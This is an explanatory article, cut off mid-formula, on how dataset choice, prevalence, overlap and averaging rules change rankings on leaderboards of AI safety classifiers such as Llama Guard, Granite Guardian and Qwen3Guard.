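# Multi-dataset leaderboards for AI safety classifiers: how dataset choice, weighting and overlap change the rankings

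## What safety classifiers are and how leaderboards rank them

A safety classifier, also called a guard model or guardrail model, is a model that labels a prompt or a response safe or unsafe. Some also name the category of harm, such as weapons or self-harm. Companies run a classifier alongside a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and AI agents, to catch harmful requests and answers that the main model's own training lets through. The classifier applies a policy, the written rules that say what counts as unsafe. Some classifiers have one policy trained into them, and others accept a new one with each request.

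Dozens of these classifiers are free to download. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) compared thirty-five of them, ranging from 22 million to 15 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Few teams can test that many themselves, but they can consult a leaderboard. Whoever builds the leaderboard runs every classifier on several test sets, combines each classifier's results into a single score and sorts by that score. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of test sets and the way their scores are combined, as well as on the classifiers.

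### Where a classifier sits and who chooses it

Artificial Analysis, in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, distinguishes input guards from output guards. An input guard checks the user's prompt before the main model runs. It is meant to stop prompts such as jailbreaks, which are worded to get around a model's safety training, and blocking them early also saves the cost of running the main model. An output guard checks the answer before the user sees it, which matters most when an innocent-looking request produces a harmful reply. The drawback is delay, since the product may have to hold back the answer until the check is done. Operators can also run a classifier over logs of past conversations to find abuse after the fact and estimate how much there is, without blocking or delaying anything.

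Even in a live product, the classifier's verdict is only a signal, and Oblakov and colleagues point out that the surrounding application decides whether to block, refuse or rewrite the message. How much false alarms and misses matter also depends on the product. A consumer chat service loses users if it keeps blocking harmless questions, while for a child-safety tool a single miss can be unacceptable. Artificial Analysis, which publishes a ranking, correctly concludes that no single classifier is best for everyone.

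The person choosing a classifier is typically a developer preparing to release a product. Mozilla.ai maintains any-guardrail, a software library that lets developers swap one classifier for another. The library's documentation, *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, lists test scores for each classifier so that users can choose "on evidence, not descriptions".

### From one test item to a rank

XSTest is a hand-written test set with 250 safe prompts that sound alarming and 200 unsafe ones. How to kill a Python process, meaning a running program, is the sort of question it labels "safe".

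Each classifier then receives the question and responds in its own format. One returns a structured record with a field for user safety, another returns yes or no, and another returns "harmful" or "unharmful". Artificial Analysis converted each response to "safe" or "unsafe" and compared it with the label. If a classifier flags the question as unsafe because it contains the word "kill", the result counts as a false positive, since the question is labeled safe.

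This puts every item in a test set into one of four cells. The table below shows the counts for HiveTraceGuard-Pro, a small classifier from the company HiveTrace, on 6,355 Russian requests that its developers garbled with tricks such as swapping keyboard layouts and inserting symbols. Oblakov and colleagues report the totals and the two error counts, and subtracting the errors from the totals gives the correct verdicts.

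| | Flagged as unsafe | Passed as safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests | 2,402 | 354 | 2,756 |
| Safe requests | 475 | 3,124 | 3,599 |

Four measures come out of this table:

- Recall is the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags: 2,402 / 2,756 = 0.872.
- The false-positive rate is the share of safe items that it flags: 475 / 3,599 = 0.132.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are unsafe: 2,402 / (2,402 + 475) = 0.835.
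- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.835 × 0.872 / (0.835 + 0.872) = 0.853.

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of its two inputs than an ordinary average is. A classifier that flagged every request in the table would have a recall of 1 but a precision of only 2,756 / 6,355 = 0.434. Their ordinary average is 0.717, and F1 is 0.605, which is still fairly high for a classifier that doesn't separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

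F1 also depends on prevalence, the share of items that are unsafe, which is 43% in the table. The same classifier was also tested on 945 AI responses, of which only 61, or 6.5%, were unsafe. It missed 10 of those and wrongly flagged 23 of the 884 safe ones. Recall was 0.836, a little lower than before, and the false-positive rate was 0.026, about a fifth of the earlier rate. Yet F1 fell to 0.756, because there were so few unsafe responses that the 23 false alarms made up almost a third of everything flagged. At a prevalence of 43%, the same recall and false-positive rate would give an F1 of about 0.89. F1 scores from different datasets are therefore not on the same scale, even though leaderboards routinely average them. For test sets that contain only unsafe items, benchmarks usually report recall alone, and a classifier that flags everything gets a perfect recall of 1.

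Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier catches 180 of XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts and wrongly flags 25 of the 250 safe ones. Its F1 is 360 / 405 = 0.889. If it also wrongly flags the Python question, its F1 falls to 360 / 406 = 0.887. XSTest is one of three component datasets in the Artificial Analysis comparison, meaning test sets whose scores go into the total. That total, or aggregate score, is an equal-weight average, which is the mean of the three dataset scores regardless of dataset size. The extra mistake therefore lowers the aggregate score by a third of the drop in F1, or about 0.0007.

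Leaderboards rank classifiers by aggregate score. Even a change of 0.0007 may matter, because neighbouring scores can be very close. In the comparison by Oblakov and colleagues, which uses a different formula, the classifiers in third and fourth place score 0.7432 and 0.7420.

### Why leaderboards average over many test sets

Until late 2024, a team that released a new classifier would typically test it on a handful of datasets of its own choosing. Bassani and Sanchez (2024), in *GuardBench*, argued that without a standard benchmark it was hard to compare results across papers, and their own table of results shows how much the choice can matter. On HateCheck and DynaHate, two sets of hateful and harmless statements, Meta's classifier Llama Guard had F1 scores of 0.942 and 0.804, against 0.921 and 0.788 for a rival called MD-Judge. On ToxicChat, which consists of real chatbot prompts, and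 BeaverTails, a set of questions with AI answers, Llama Guard had 0.561 and 0.686 and MD-Judge 0.816 and 0.887. A paper that used only the hate-speech sets would have declared Llama Guard the winner, and a paper that used only the other two would have found it far behind. (MD-Judge's developers had trained it on data from ToxicChat and BeaverTails, which is a problem of its own.)

The metrics differed too. Some earlier papers used the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises a classifier's performance across all possible cut-offs between safe and unsafe, while Bassani and Sanchez used F1 and recall. In its documentation, Mozilla.ai now treats two scores as comparable only if they share the same dataset release, label conversion, metric, cut-off rule and testing software. Hardly any pair of scores from separate papers would meet all these conditions. Testing every classifier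 with the same software on many datasets solves most of these problems, and four such efforts come up repeatedly.

GuardBench comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. Bassani and Sanchez collected 35 existing datasets, made five new ones and ran 13 models on all 40. They also provided a software library so that others could run the same tests. The public leaderboard, which followed in 2025, reduces the benchmark to six F1 scores, one each for English prompts, English responses, and prompts in German, French, Italian and Spanish, and ranks models by the mean of the six.

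White Circle released *CircleGuardBench* in May 2025. The test covers 17 categories of harm and includes jailbreak versions of the harmful questions. Its score combines accuracy with speed, so a flawless but very slow classifier gets at most 0.7. White Circle launched the leaderboard together with two of its own moderation models, which it says beat several well-known competitors. Other developers can run the test themselves and upload the results, which appear once validated, according to White Circle's *CircleGuardBench Leaderboard* (2025).

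HiveTrace, which sells monitoring and guardrails and also releases its own classifiers, runs GuardRate. HiveTrace's *Methodology* explains that GuardRate groups datasets by topic and combines the scores so that a poor score in one group drags down the total. In September 2026, Oblakov and colleagues at HiveTrace applied the same formula to 44 datasets in 19 groups. They report that their own model came third, or fifth when they left out the three groups built from HiveTrace's internal data.

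The smallest of the four is the 2026 comparison that Artificial Analysis made in partnership with NVIDIA. It averages F1 across XSTest, ToxicChat and WildGuardTest (7,232 prompts in total), with equal weight for each dataset, and reports speed separately. NVIDIA's classifiers are among those tested, though Artificial Analysis states that it did the analysis independently. Artificial Analysis describes the result as "short of a full" benchmark launch.

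Some of these leaderboards show more recent activity than others. As of March 2026, the code in AmenRa's *guardbench-leaderboard*, the repository behind the GuardBench table, had not changed for eight months. The GuardBench library itself kept growing for longer, and a copy of its project page lists four additional datasets in October 2025. For CircleGuardBench, the code in White Circle's *circle-guard-bench* had not changed for four months as of October 2025. New results can enter a leaderboard without a code change, so this evidence is indirect, but it suggests that both tables slowed down within months of their launch. GuardRate was online in August 2026 and, with HiveTrace's paper from September, shows the clearest signs of recent work. The Artificial Analysis comparison is a single article with no commitment to regular updates.

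### What IBM made of its first place

Companies pay attention to these leaderboards. A week after the GuardBench leaderboard went live, IBM Research announced in *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* that its Granite Guardian classifiers held six of the top ten places, including the first three. IBM reported scores of 86% and 85% for its best four models. The only other companies in the top ten were NVIDIA and Meta, whose models scored 82%, 80%, 78% and 76%.

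IBM took the result as further confirmation of what its models can do, and the researcher Inkit Padhi said it was good to see how well they generalised to benchmarks that the team had not tried. This interpretation has some merit, because Bassani and Sanchez had published their benchmark before IBM released Granite Guardian and, unlike White Circle and HiveTrace, had no competing product.

Prasanna Sattigeri, who led the project, credited Granite Guardian's good scores in other languages to the strength of the underlying Granite language model, because IBM had trained the classifier on English data only. He may be partly right, but results in the GuardBench paper show that the underlying model can't be the whole explanation. Llama Guard and a variant called Llama Guard Defensive are both built on Llama 2. On German translations of the English prompts, Llama Guard's F1 drops from 0.816 to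 0.718, and the variant's only from 0.850 to 0.819. The difference comes from the additional safety training that NVIDIA gave the variant. IBM's team also attributed much of the Granite Guardian models' ability to the quality of their training data, which it had hired people from diverse backgrounds to label. A leaderboard can't test that, because the classifiers on it differ in their data, underlying models and policies all at once.

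The announcement also overstates what GuardBench covers. IBM says it measures how well classifiers detect harmful content, hallucinated content (made-up or unsupported statements) and jailbreak attempts. But Bassani and Sanchez deliberately left out jailbreak prompts, and their labels mark text only as safe or unsafe, not as true or false. Granite Guardian may well be good at detecting hallucinations and jailbreaks, but its first place on GuardBench isn't evidence that it is.

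The remaining lead over the best competitor is about four points, on one collection of datasets averaged in one way. Bassani and Sanchez warn that their datasets may lack content that is unsafe in a specific field such as finance, and they did not test any classifier under a policy adapted to a particular use. According to Mozilla.ai's *Introducing any-guardrail*, one of the biggest complaints about these models is that they don't work well in a company's own setting. It is therefore unclear how well a four-point lead predicts which classifier will make fewer mistakes on a developer's own users' messages, under the developer's own rules.

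## Which datasets are included, and what each brings with it

IBM's four-point lead came from one collection of datasets that Bassani and Sanchez selected. They began with a literature review and SafetyPrompts, an online catalogue of safety datasets. They considered more than 100 and kept 35, all in English.

To be included, a dataset had to be public, carry a permissive licence and contain text that resembles what people send to a chatbot or get back from one. Its labels had to match widely accepted harms such as hate, violence, weapons and self-harm. Posts from social networks and forums were excluded because people write differently there. Multiple-choice tests, sentence-completion sets and jailbreaks were also excluded, although the plain harmful requests in jailbreak datasets were kept. Datasets labelled by an automatic tool, such as Google's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity,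 were rejected too. This rule makes sense because a test set labelled by one classifier mostly measures how far other classifiers agree with it.

The rules don't guarantee that a person judged every item. In 12 of the 35 datasets, the label follows from how the dataset was made. AdvBench, for example, includes 520 instructions that a language model wrote to be harmful, so all 520 count as unsafe.

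### Nineteen datasets with nothing safe in them

In Bassani and Sanchez's published list, 19 of the 35 datasets contain only unsafe items. All 19 are prompt datasets, and they make up about two thirds of the 28 datasets of that type. The seven conversation datasets all include safe items.

Many of the 35 datasets originally had a different purpose, such as testing whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests. A list of harmful requests is enough for that test, but it can only measure a safety classifier's recall.

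Llama Guard Defensive, which NVIDIA trained with a strict policy, has a mean recall of 0.899 (17.078 / 19) on the 19 datasets, compared with 0.864 for MD-Judge and 0.802 for Llama Guard 2. The order reverses on XSTest, which includes 250 safe prompts, with an F1 of 0.891 for Llama Guard 2, 0.858 for MD-Judge and 0.783 for Llama Guard Defensive. If Llama Guard Defensive caught all 200 unsafe prompts, its F1 implies about 111 false alarms, since 400 / (400 + 111) = 0.783. If it caught 180, its F1 implies about 80. In either case, it flagged roughly a third or more of the safe prompts.

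Averaging makes the problem worse, because it would rank a program that flags everything above every model in the GuardBench paper. On a mixed dataset, such a program has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence p, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). These scores add up to about 5.10 over GuardBench's nine mixed prompt datasets. The program scores 1 on each of the other 19, so its mean is 24.10 / 28 = 0.861. The best two models in the paper, Llama Guard Defensive and MD-Judge, have means of 23.39 / 28 = 0.835 and 22.92 / 28 = 0.819.

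Bassani and Sanchez didn't publish such an average, and they warn that a good result on an unsafe-only dataset is not evidence of general quality. Anyone who averages the columns of the paper's results table will run into this problem, but the later GuardBench leaderboard avoids it by using F1 scores for whole groups of datasets.

### A benchmark built mostly from one excluded dataset

In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) ranked 14 classifiers by their recall on 79,331 items from four sources. RealToxicityPrompts supplies 67,521 of the items, or 85%. BeaverTails adds 11,553, StrongREJECT 154 and HarmBench 103. The last three contribute only unsafe items, so all 35,938 safe ones come from RealToxicityPrompts.

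GuardBench's rules exclude RealToxicityPrompts because it is a sentence-completion dataset and because its labels come from Perspective. Each item pairs a prompt, which is the opening of a text, with its continuation, and Perspective scored both for several kinds of toxicity. Harsh and colleagues averaged the two scores for each of seven kinds and labelled the item unsafe if the highest average was above 0.5. But they say they tested the classifiers on the prompts only. If a prompt scores 0.2 and its continuation 0.9, the average is 0.55 and the item counts as unsafe, although the classifier is given only the harmless prompt. A prompt that scores 0.8 with a continuation at 0.1 averages 0.45, so a classifier that flags it gets a false positive.

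The authors also tried other cut-offs. At 0.3, 60,042 of the RealToxicityPrompts items count as unsafe, and at 0.7 only 7,562 do. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has the highest recall at every cut-off, but the rest of the ranking is less stable than the authors conclude. PoliteGuard, a small Intel model that detects impolite language, is fourth at 0.3, ninth at 0.5 and tenth at 0.7.

Harsh and colleagues also limited which harms they included. They kept eight categories, including profanity, threats and harassment, that they placed under "safety" in a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They removed cybercrime, terrorism, weapons and financial crime, which they placed under other headings. This cut HarmBench from 400 items to 103. A classifier's score therefore depends partly on whether it flags swearing, but not on whether it catches requests for help with hacking.

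### One classifier, 13th and joint first

GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI classifier that reads a written policy and reasons about it before answering, comes 13th of 14 in this benchmark and catches only 25% of the unsafe items. It does much better elsewhere. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a classifier from the French company Mistral, reports that the two classifiers tied for first place among ten, with an average F1 of 84.9%. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B an F1 of 82.9% on the moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022, level with the larger version of the model and slightly ahead of the four other OpenAI models tested. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) places it sixth of seven on public datasets, but three of the seven were larger general-purpose language models.

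Differences in what the datasets label unsafe explain part of the gap. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B catches 81% of the unsafe items in HarmBench and 83% of those in StrongREJECT, both of which consist of plainly harmful requests. It catches 20% in RealToxicityPrompts, where the items are unfinished sentences labeled for toxicity. A classifier that detects requests for harmful help is unlikely to flag a sentence fragment that is merely rude.

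They can't explain all of it, though. On BeaverTails, which has labels from human annotators, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B catches only 36% of harmful items, while each of the five leading classifiers catches at least 85%. Ovalle and colleagues also tested it on BeaverTails and report an F1 of 0.722. Even if every flag was correct, that F1 requires a recall of at least 0.722 / (2 − 0.722) = 0.565. Ovalle and colleagues used a different selection of items, showed the classifier the AI's answer along with the question, and supplied their own policy.

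The policy text alone may affect scores a lot. On OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset, the same classifier scores 82.9% with OpenAI's policies and 72.0% with the policy that Ovalle and colleagues gave it. Harsh and colleagues wrote their own policy prompts, one for each category. Their unusual labels, the missing answers and the policy wording probably all contributed to the classifier's 13th place, so that ranking is weak evidence that the classifier itself is poor.

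*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows an even larger swing. Its authors collected more than 150 real policy documents from eight fields, such as finance, law and education, and had language models write examples that break each rule, along with harmless counterparts. The dataset covers field-specific harms that GuardBench lacks. A classifier listed as MDJudge 1, apparently the MD-Judge that did best on GuardBench's conversations, has an F1 below 0.10 in 11 of the 12 subject areas. Its successor scores between 0.57 and 0.89 across the same areas. Unfamiliar subjects could explain some of the drop, but MDJudge 1 also catches only about 1% of the unsafe social-media items, where the subjects are familiar. That looks more like the result of a wrong input format or a misreading of the classifier's answers.

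### Each dataset brings its own prevalence

Even with perfect labels and a correct setup, F1 shifts with prevalence, and a short formula gives the size of the shift. Let r be recall, f the false-positive rate and p the prevalence. As shares of all items, the classifier catches rp, misses (1 − r)p and raises f(1 − p) false alarms. F1 is twice the catches, divided by twice the catches plus the misses and false alarms. This simplifies to

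F1 = 2rp / (p(1 + r) + f(1 − p)).

A classifier with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 would have an F1 of 0.90 on a dataset where half the items are unsafe, but only 0.56 on ToxicChat, where about 7% are. Out of 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, it would catch 63 of the 70 unsafe ones but also flag 93 of the 930 safe ones, so most of its flags would be wrong.

The table applies the formula to six test sets, so its F1 scores are calculated rather than measured. The prevalence for ToxicChat is from Artificial Analysis, and the other prevalences are calculated from item counts that Ovalle and colleagues published.

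| Test set | Unsafe items | F1 at recall 0.9 and false-positive rate 0.1 | F1 if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, prompts | 7% | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| WildGuardTest, responses | 17% | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| OpenAI Moderation, prompts | 31% | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| WildGuardTest, prompts | 44% | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| BeaverTails, responses | 57% | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench, prompts | 100% | 0.95 | 1.00 |

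Prevalence can change rankings as well as scores, because it changes how much each kind of mistake affects F1. Halving the false-positive rate to 0.05 raises F1 from 0.56 to 0.70 on ToxicChat, but only from 0.90 to 0.92 on a balanced dataset. Datasets with few unsafe items therefore favour classifiers that rarely raise false alarms, while those with many favour classifiers that flag a lot.

In GuardBench's results, the ranking of NVIDIA's two variants of Llama Guard, one trained with a strict policy and one with a permissive policy, depends on the dataset. The permissive variant is ahead on ToxicChat, by 0.678 to 0.577, and on OpenAI's moderation dataset, by 0.756 to 0.658. The strict one is ahead on BeaverTails, by 0.778 to 0.755, and on all 19 unsafe-only datasets. The permissive variant also leads on the hate-speech sets DynaHate and HateCheck, where more than half the items are unsafe,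 so the share of unsafe items isn't the only influence. Still, adding a few more datasets of one kind or the other could put either variant ahead on a leaderboard.

### Datasets that repeat one another

GuardBench has 40 datasets, but they are not all independent. Of these, 35 already existed, and they come from 29 papers. AdvBench, HarmfulQA and DICES each appear as two datasets, and one paper supplied four.

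Bassani and Sanchez made five of the datasets themselves, reusing prompts from the others. For four of the five, they used a translation model to translate about 31,000 English prompts into German, French, Italian and Spanish. Native speakers rated roughly 100 translations per language and gave them an average of more than four out of five. Each translated dataset has 30,852 prompts, so the four together have 123,408, or 53% of GuardBench's 233,176 items.

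The GuardBench leaderboard has the same repetition. Five of the six F1 scores it averages are for the English prompts and their four translations, so five sixths of the final score comes from largely the same requests. If few of the English prompts involve financial fraud, the same is true of the translations, and any wrong label in English is repeated in them.

The translations add a test of whether a classifier understands each language. MD-Judge has the best F1 on the English prompts, 0.861, but falls to 0.683 in German, behind all four versions of Llama Guard. That is useful to know for a product with German users, but four of the six scores measure an ability that an English-only product doesn't need.

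UnsafeQA, the fifth new dataset, is harder to recognise as a repeat because its answers are new. Bassani and Sanchez took unsafe questions and instructions from earlier datasets and had an uncensored language model answer them, telling it in some cases to be helpful and harmless and in others to comply. This produced 22,180 question-and-answer pairs, half of them unsafe. They labelled the pairs according to what they had told the model to do, and checked only a sample by hand.

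For its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen Team similarly gave the prompts from the BeaverTails test set to reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and had people label the output. The team's own comparison includes both BeaverTails and the resulting dataset, called Think or Qwen3GuardTest. Mistral and Reflection (the company behind Iris Content Guard) later included both in their comparisons. Readers would not know from the names that the two datasets use the same prompts.

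The results that Ovalle and colleagues report for seven classifiers allow a rough check of how much shared prompts distort a ranking. Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Between BeaverTails and Think, which share prompts, the squared differences in rank add up to 14, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 14) / (7 × 48) = 0.75. Between BeaverTails and Aegis 2.0, an NVIDIA dataset with a different origin, they add up to only 2, and the correlation is 0.96. Seven classifiers are too few for a firm conclusion, but here the pair that shares prompts agreed less than the pair with different origins. Think's new answers seem to have made it a partly different test. Counting shared prompts is therefore not enough to tell how much independent evidence a collection provides.

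One name can also stand for several datasets, so two leaderboards that list the same names may not use the same items. BeaverTails has 11,088 items in GuardBench, 55% of them unsafe. Calvi and colleagues use a BeaverTails test set of 3,021 items, and Harsh and colleagues use 11,553 items, all unsafe. ToxicChat has 5,083 prompts in GuardBench and 2,853 in Mistral's comparison.

### Test sets that developers choose for themselves

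Developers who release a classifier usually publish their own comparison, and they take many of the datasets from earlier comparisons. The Qwen Team says its English test sets generally follow those of WildGuard, a classifier from the Allen Institute for AI. Mistral's 13 text datasets include all 11 English datasets in the Qwen report. The table shows which datasets four developers used and how their own classifiers performed.

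| Report and classifier | Public test sets | Developer's own test | Result for the developer's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Team: Qwen3Guard-8B | ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation, Aegis, Aegis 2.0, SimpleSafetyTests, HarmBench, WildGuardTest, SafeRLHF, BeaverTails, XSTest | Think | First on English prompts, 90.0 to 87.0 |
| Calvi and colleagues: Shieldstral | The same ten, Think and two multilingual sets | Test of adapting to new policies | Tied for first on text; second on its own test, 91.3 to 94.1 |
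| Ovalle and colleagues: Iris Content Guard | Aegis 2.0, HarmBench, OpenAI Moderation, WildGuardTest, BeaverTails, XSTest, Think | Iris Safety Evaluations | Second to Shieldstral on the original labels; first on its own test |
| OpenAI: GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | OpenAI Moderation, ToxicChat | Test with several policies at once | Tied for first on OpenAI Moderation, third of six on the other two; all rivals are OpenAI's |

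Qwen3Guard's first place on English prompts depends on how the Qwen Team calculated the average. The classifier can label a prompt "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". Strict mode counts controversial prompts as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. The team used whichever mode scored higher on each of the seven datasets, which gives the 8-billion-parameter version an average of 90.0. Its average is 86.2 if strict mode is used throughout and 86.3 if loose mode is, both below PolyGuard-Qwen's 87.0. These lower figures are the fair ones, because a user can't switch modes according to which benchmark a message comes from. Qwen3Guard's lead on responses is more secure, since even the smallest version averages 81.6 in strict mode throughout, ahead of WildGuard's 79.9.

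Ovalle and colleagues changed the test sets instead. They used two language models to check each item against Reflection's policy, then removed the items whose original label both models rejected. This removed 891 requests, or 16% of the total, and 792 of them had been labelled harmful. On the original labels, Shieldstral leads Iris Content Guard by 0.819 to 0.816 on requests. After the filtering, Iris leads by 0.941 to 0.874. Filtering is reasonable because a classifier shouldn't lose points for following its policy correctly, but the filtered scores measure how well the classifiers apply Reflection's rules. Reflection had trained Iris on those rules, while Shieldstral received them only in its prompt. The team published both versions, so readers can see the difference.

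Classifiers also tend to do well on datasets from their own developers. In the Qwen Team's comparison, NVIDIA's NemoGuard scores highest on the Aegis 2.0 prompts, with 86.8 against 86.3 for PolyGuard-Qwen and 86.1 for the largest Qwen3Guard. NemoGuard averages only 82.9 over all seven prompt datasets, so it seems to rank first on Aegis 2.0 because NVIDIA also made that dataset.

WildGuard ties for first on the prompts of WildGuardTest. *TRACE* (2026) lists WildGuard's training data as WildGuardTrain, the companion to WildGuardTest. Developers can also prepare for a well-known test without using its items. According to *Granite Guardian* (2024), IBM generated harmless training prompts from XSTest's ten categories of safe requests that sound alarming. This training may well teach a useful skill, but it also makes the kinds of prompts in XSTest more familiar to IBM's classifier than to others.

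There are still good reasons to let developers choose the datasets. They know which input format and settings their classifier needs, and the results for GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B and MDJudge 1 suggest that an outside test can go badly wrong without that knowledge. Developers also need tests for abilities that public datasets don't cover. Mistral built its own test because existing benchmarks couldn't show whether a classifier adapts to categories it hasn't seen before, and then reported that OpenAI's classifier did better on it than Mistral's own.

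Dataset choice also affects how specialised classifiers rank. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) describes a small model for detecting prompt injection, text meant to hijack an AI system's instructions. In a comparison on 22 benchmarks, an earlier version of the model beats IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 on the prompt-injection datasets but loses clearly on ToxicChat, with an F1 of 0.220 against 0.691. A general leaderboard would rank it near the bottom, which would mislead someone who only needs protection against prompt injection.

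Results that go against the developer's interest, like Mistral's second place on its own test, deserve the most trust. A narrow win deserves much less, especially if it depends on a choice that only the winner made.

An outside tester can take many of these choices away from the developer, but may have ties of its own. Artificial Analysis partnered on its comparison with NVIDIA, which made four of the 15 models tested, counting variants of the same model once. The article doesn't specify what NVIDIA contributed or whether it helped choose the datasets. In the comparison's favour, none of the three datasets comes from NVIDIA, and Aegis 2.0, where NemoGuard does so well, isn't among them. Artificial Analysis also published every prompt it used.

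The classifiers also differed in who wrote their prompts. NVIDIA's used their own built-in or documented prompts, while Artificial Analysis wrote the policy text for GPT-OSS-Safeguard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, which expect the user to supply a policy. This is reasonable, but a change of policy coincided with an eleven-point drop for GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B on OpenAI's own dataset, so these three were at greater risk than NVIDIA's classifiers of losing points to wording that didn't suit them.

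## How dataset scores are combined into one number

A leaderboard also needs a rule for combining each classifier's dataset scores into a single number, and the rule can determine which classifier ranks first. Harsh and colleagues published results for 14 classifiers on four datasets. Depending on the rule applied to those results, the top classifier is Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety or the Allen Institute's WildGuard.

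### Counting datasets or counting items

The usual rule is the equal-weight average. If a classifier scores s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₖ on k datasets, then

equal-weight average = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ) / k.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) describes the mean as the default in many well-known AI benchmarks, despite a long history of criticism. With a mean, a point gained on one dataset makes up for a point lost on any other, which is sensible only if the two points are worth the same. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), which proposes rankings based on voting rules, argues that the mean treats all metrics as if they were of the same kind. F1 scores from datasets with different prevalence are not of the same kind.

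Artificial Analysis weighted its three datasets equally so that the largest, ToxicChat, would not dominate. ToxicChat supplies 5,083 of the 7,232 prompts (70%), and equal weights cut its share of the combined score to a third. They also make each XSTest prompt count about eleven times as much as each ToxicChat prompt (5,083 / 450 = 11.3), although real users wrote the ToxicChat prompts and researchers wrote those in XSTest.

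The main alternative is a pooled score, which treats all the items as one big dataset. For recall,

pooled recall = unsafe items caught in all datasets / unsafe items in all datasets,

so each dataset counts in proportion to its number of unsafe items.

On a single dataset, F1 is twice the number of unsafe items the classifier flags, divided by the number of unsafe items plus the total number of flagged items. Pooled F1 adds up the numerators and denominators separately across datasets, then divides. Each dataset's weight is therefore its number of unsafe items plus its number of flagged items. Because classifiers flag different numbers of items, the weights differ from one classifier to the next.

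A classifier with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 on all three of Artificial Analysis's datasets would flag about 793 prompts in ToxicChat. ToxicChat has about 356 unsafe prompts, and adding the two counts gives its weight in pooled F1, 1,149. WildGuardTest's weight would be about 1,516 and XSTest's about 405. ToxicChat would therefore have 37% of the total weight, only slightly more than it has now, so Artificial Analysis's worry that one dataset would dominate is not a strong argument against pooling F1.

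It is a good argument against a different rule, the size-weighted average, which multiplies each dataset's score by its number of items n, safe and unsafe alike:

size-weighted average = (n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + … + nₖsₖ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ).

Under this rule, ToxicChat would get its full 70%. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule for a family of classifiers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. It does so because its benchmarks range from about 100 to 3,000 items.

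On six prompt datasets, the 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner has a size-weighted average of 81.09 and WildGuard 77.99, a lead of 3.1 points. Recalculated with equal weights, the lead almost vanishes:

- GuardReasoner 8B: (78.79 + 91.86 + 72.00 + 90.18 + 99.50 + 89.17) / 6 = 86.9
- WildGuard: (70.80 + 98.90 + 72.10 + 89.40 + 99.50 + 88.90) / 6 = 86.6

ToxicChat has 2,853 of the 6,987 prompts in this comparison. GuardReasoner leads WildGuard by 7.99 points on ToxicChat, which adds 7.99 × 2,853 / 6,987 = 3.26 points to its lead in the weighted average. This is more than the entire lead. Liu and colleagues also trained GuardReasoner on ToxicChat's training set. WildGuard does better on HarmBench by about seven points, but HarmBench has only 239 prompts, so this barely affects the average. The 3-billion-parameter GuardReasoner leads WildGuard by 2.8 points when datasets are weighted by size and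 is level with it when they are weighted equally.

Neither convention is standard, even among closely related papers. *ReasoningShield* (2025) compares its own classifiers with GuardReasoner and reports the unweighted mean of four F1 scores. A reader who sees "average F1" in both papers would have to check how each one calculates it to learn that the two averages differ.

### How much a bad score should cost

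All these rules let a very good result offset a very bad one. In an invented example, one classifier scores 0.95 on violence, 0.95 on weapons and 0.50 on self-harm, while a more even classifier scores 0.80, 0.80 and 0.78. The harmonic mean, used in F1, is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. The geometric mean of three scores is the cube root of their product.

| Rule | 0.95, 0.95, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.78 |
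|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.40 / 3 = 0.800 | 2.38 / 3 = 0.793 |
| Geometric mean | ∛0.451 = 0.767 | ∛0.499 = 0.793 |
| Harmonic mean | 3 / 4.105 = 0.731 | 3 / 3.782 = 0.793 |

The uneven classifier wins on the arithmetic mean and loses on the other two. It would tie with a self-harm score of 0.48 under the arithmetic mean, 0.55 under the geometric mean and 0.60 under the harmonic mean.

How much a small gain on one dataset raises the combined score depends on which mean is used. The arithmetic mean rises by the same amount whatever the dataset's starting score, s. With the geometric mean, the effect is proportional to 1/s, so an extra point on self-harm raises the mean 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9 times as much as an extra point on weapons. With the harmonic mean, the effect is proportional to 1/s², and the ratio is 3.6. Choosing the harmonic mean therefore means accepting large losses elsewhere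 to fix the worst weakness, which is reasonable for a general-purpose chatbot but odd for a product whose users never raise the weak subject.

GuardRate uses both means. HiveTrace calculates a score for each dataset from recall r and the false-positive rate f:

dataset score = 2r(1 − f) / (r + 1 − f).

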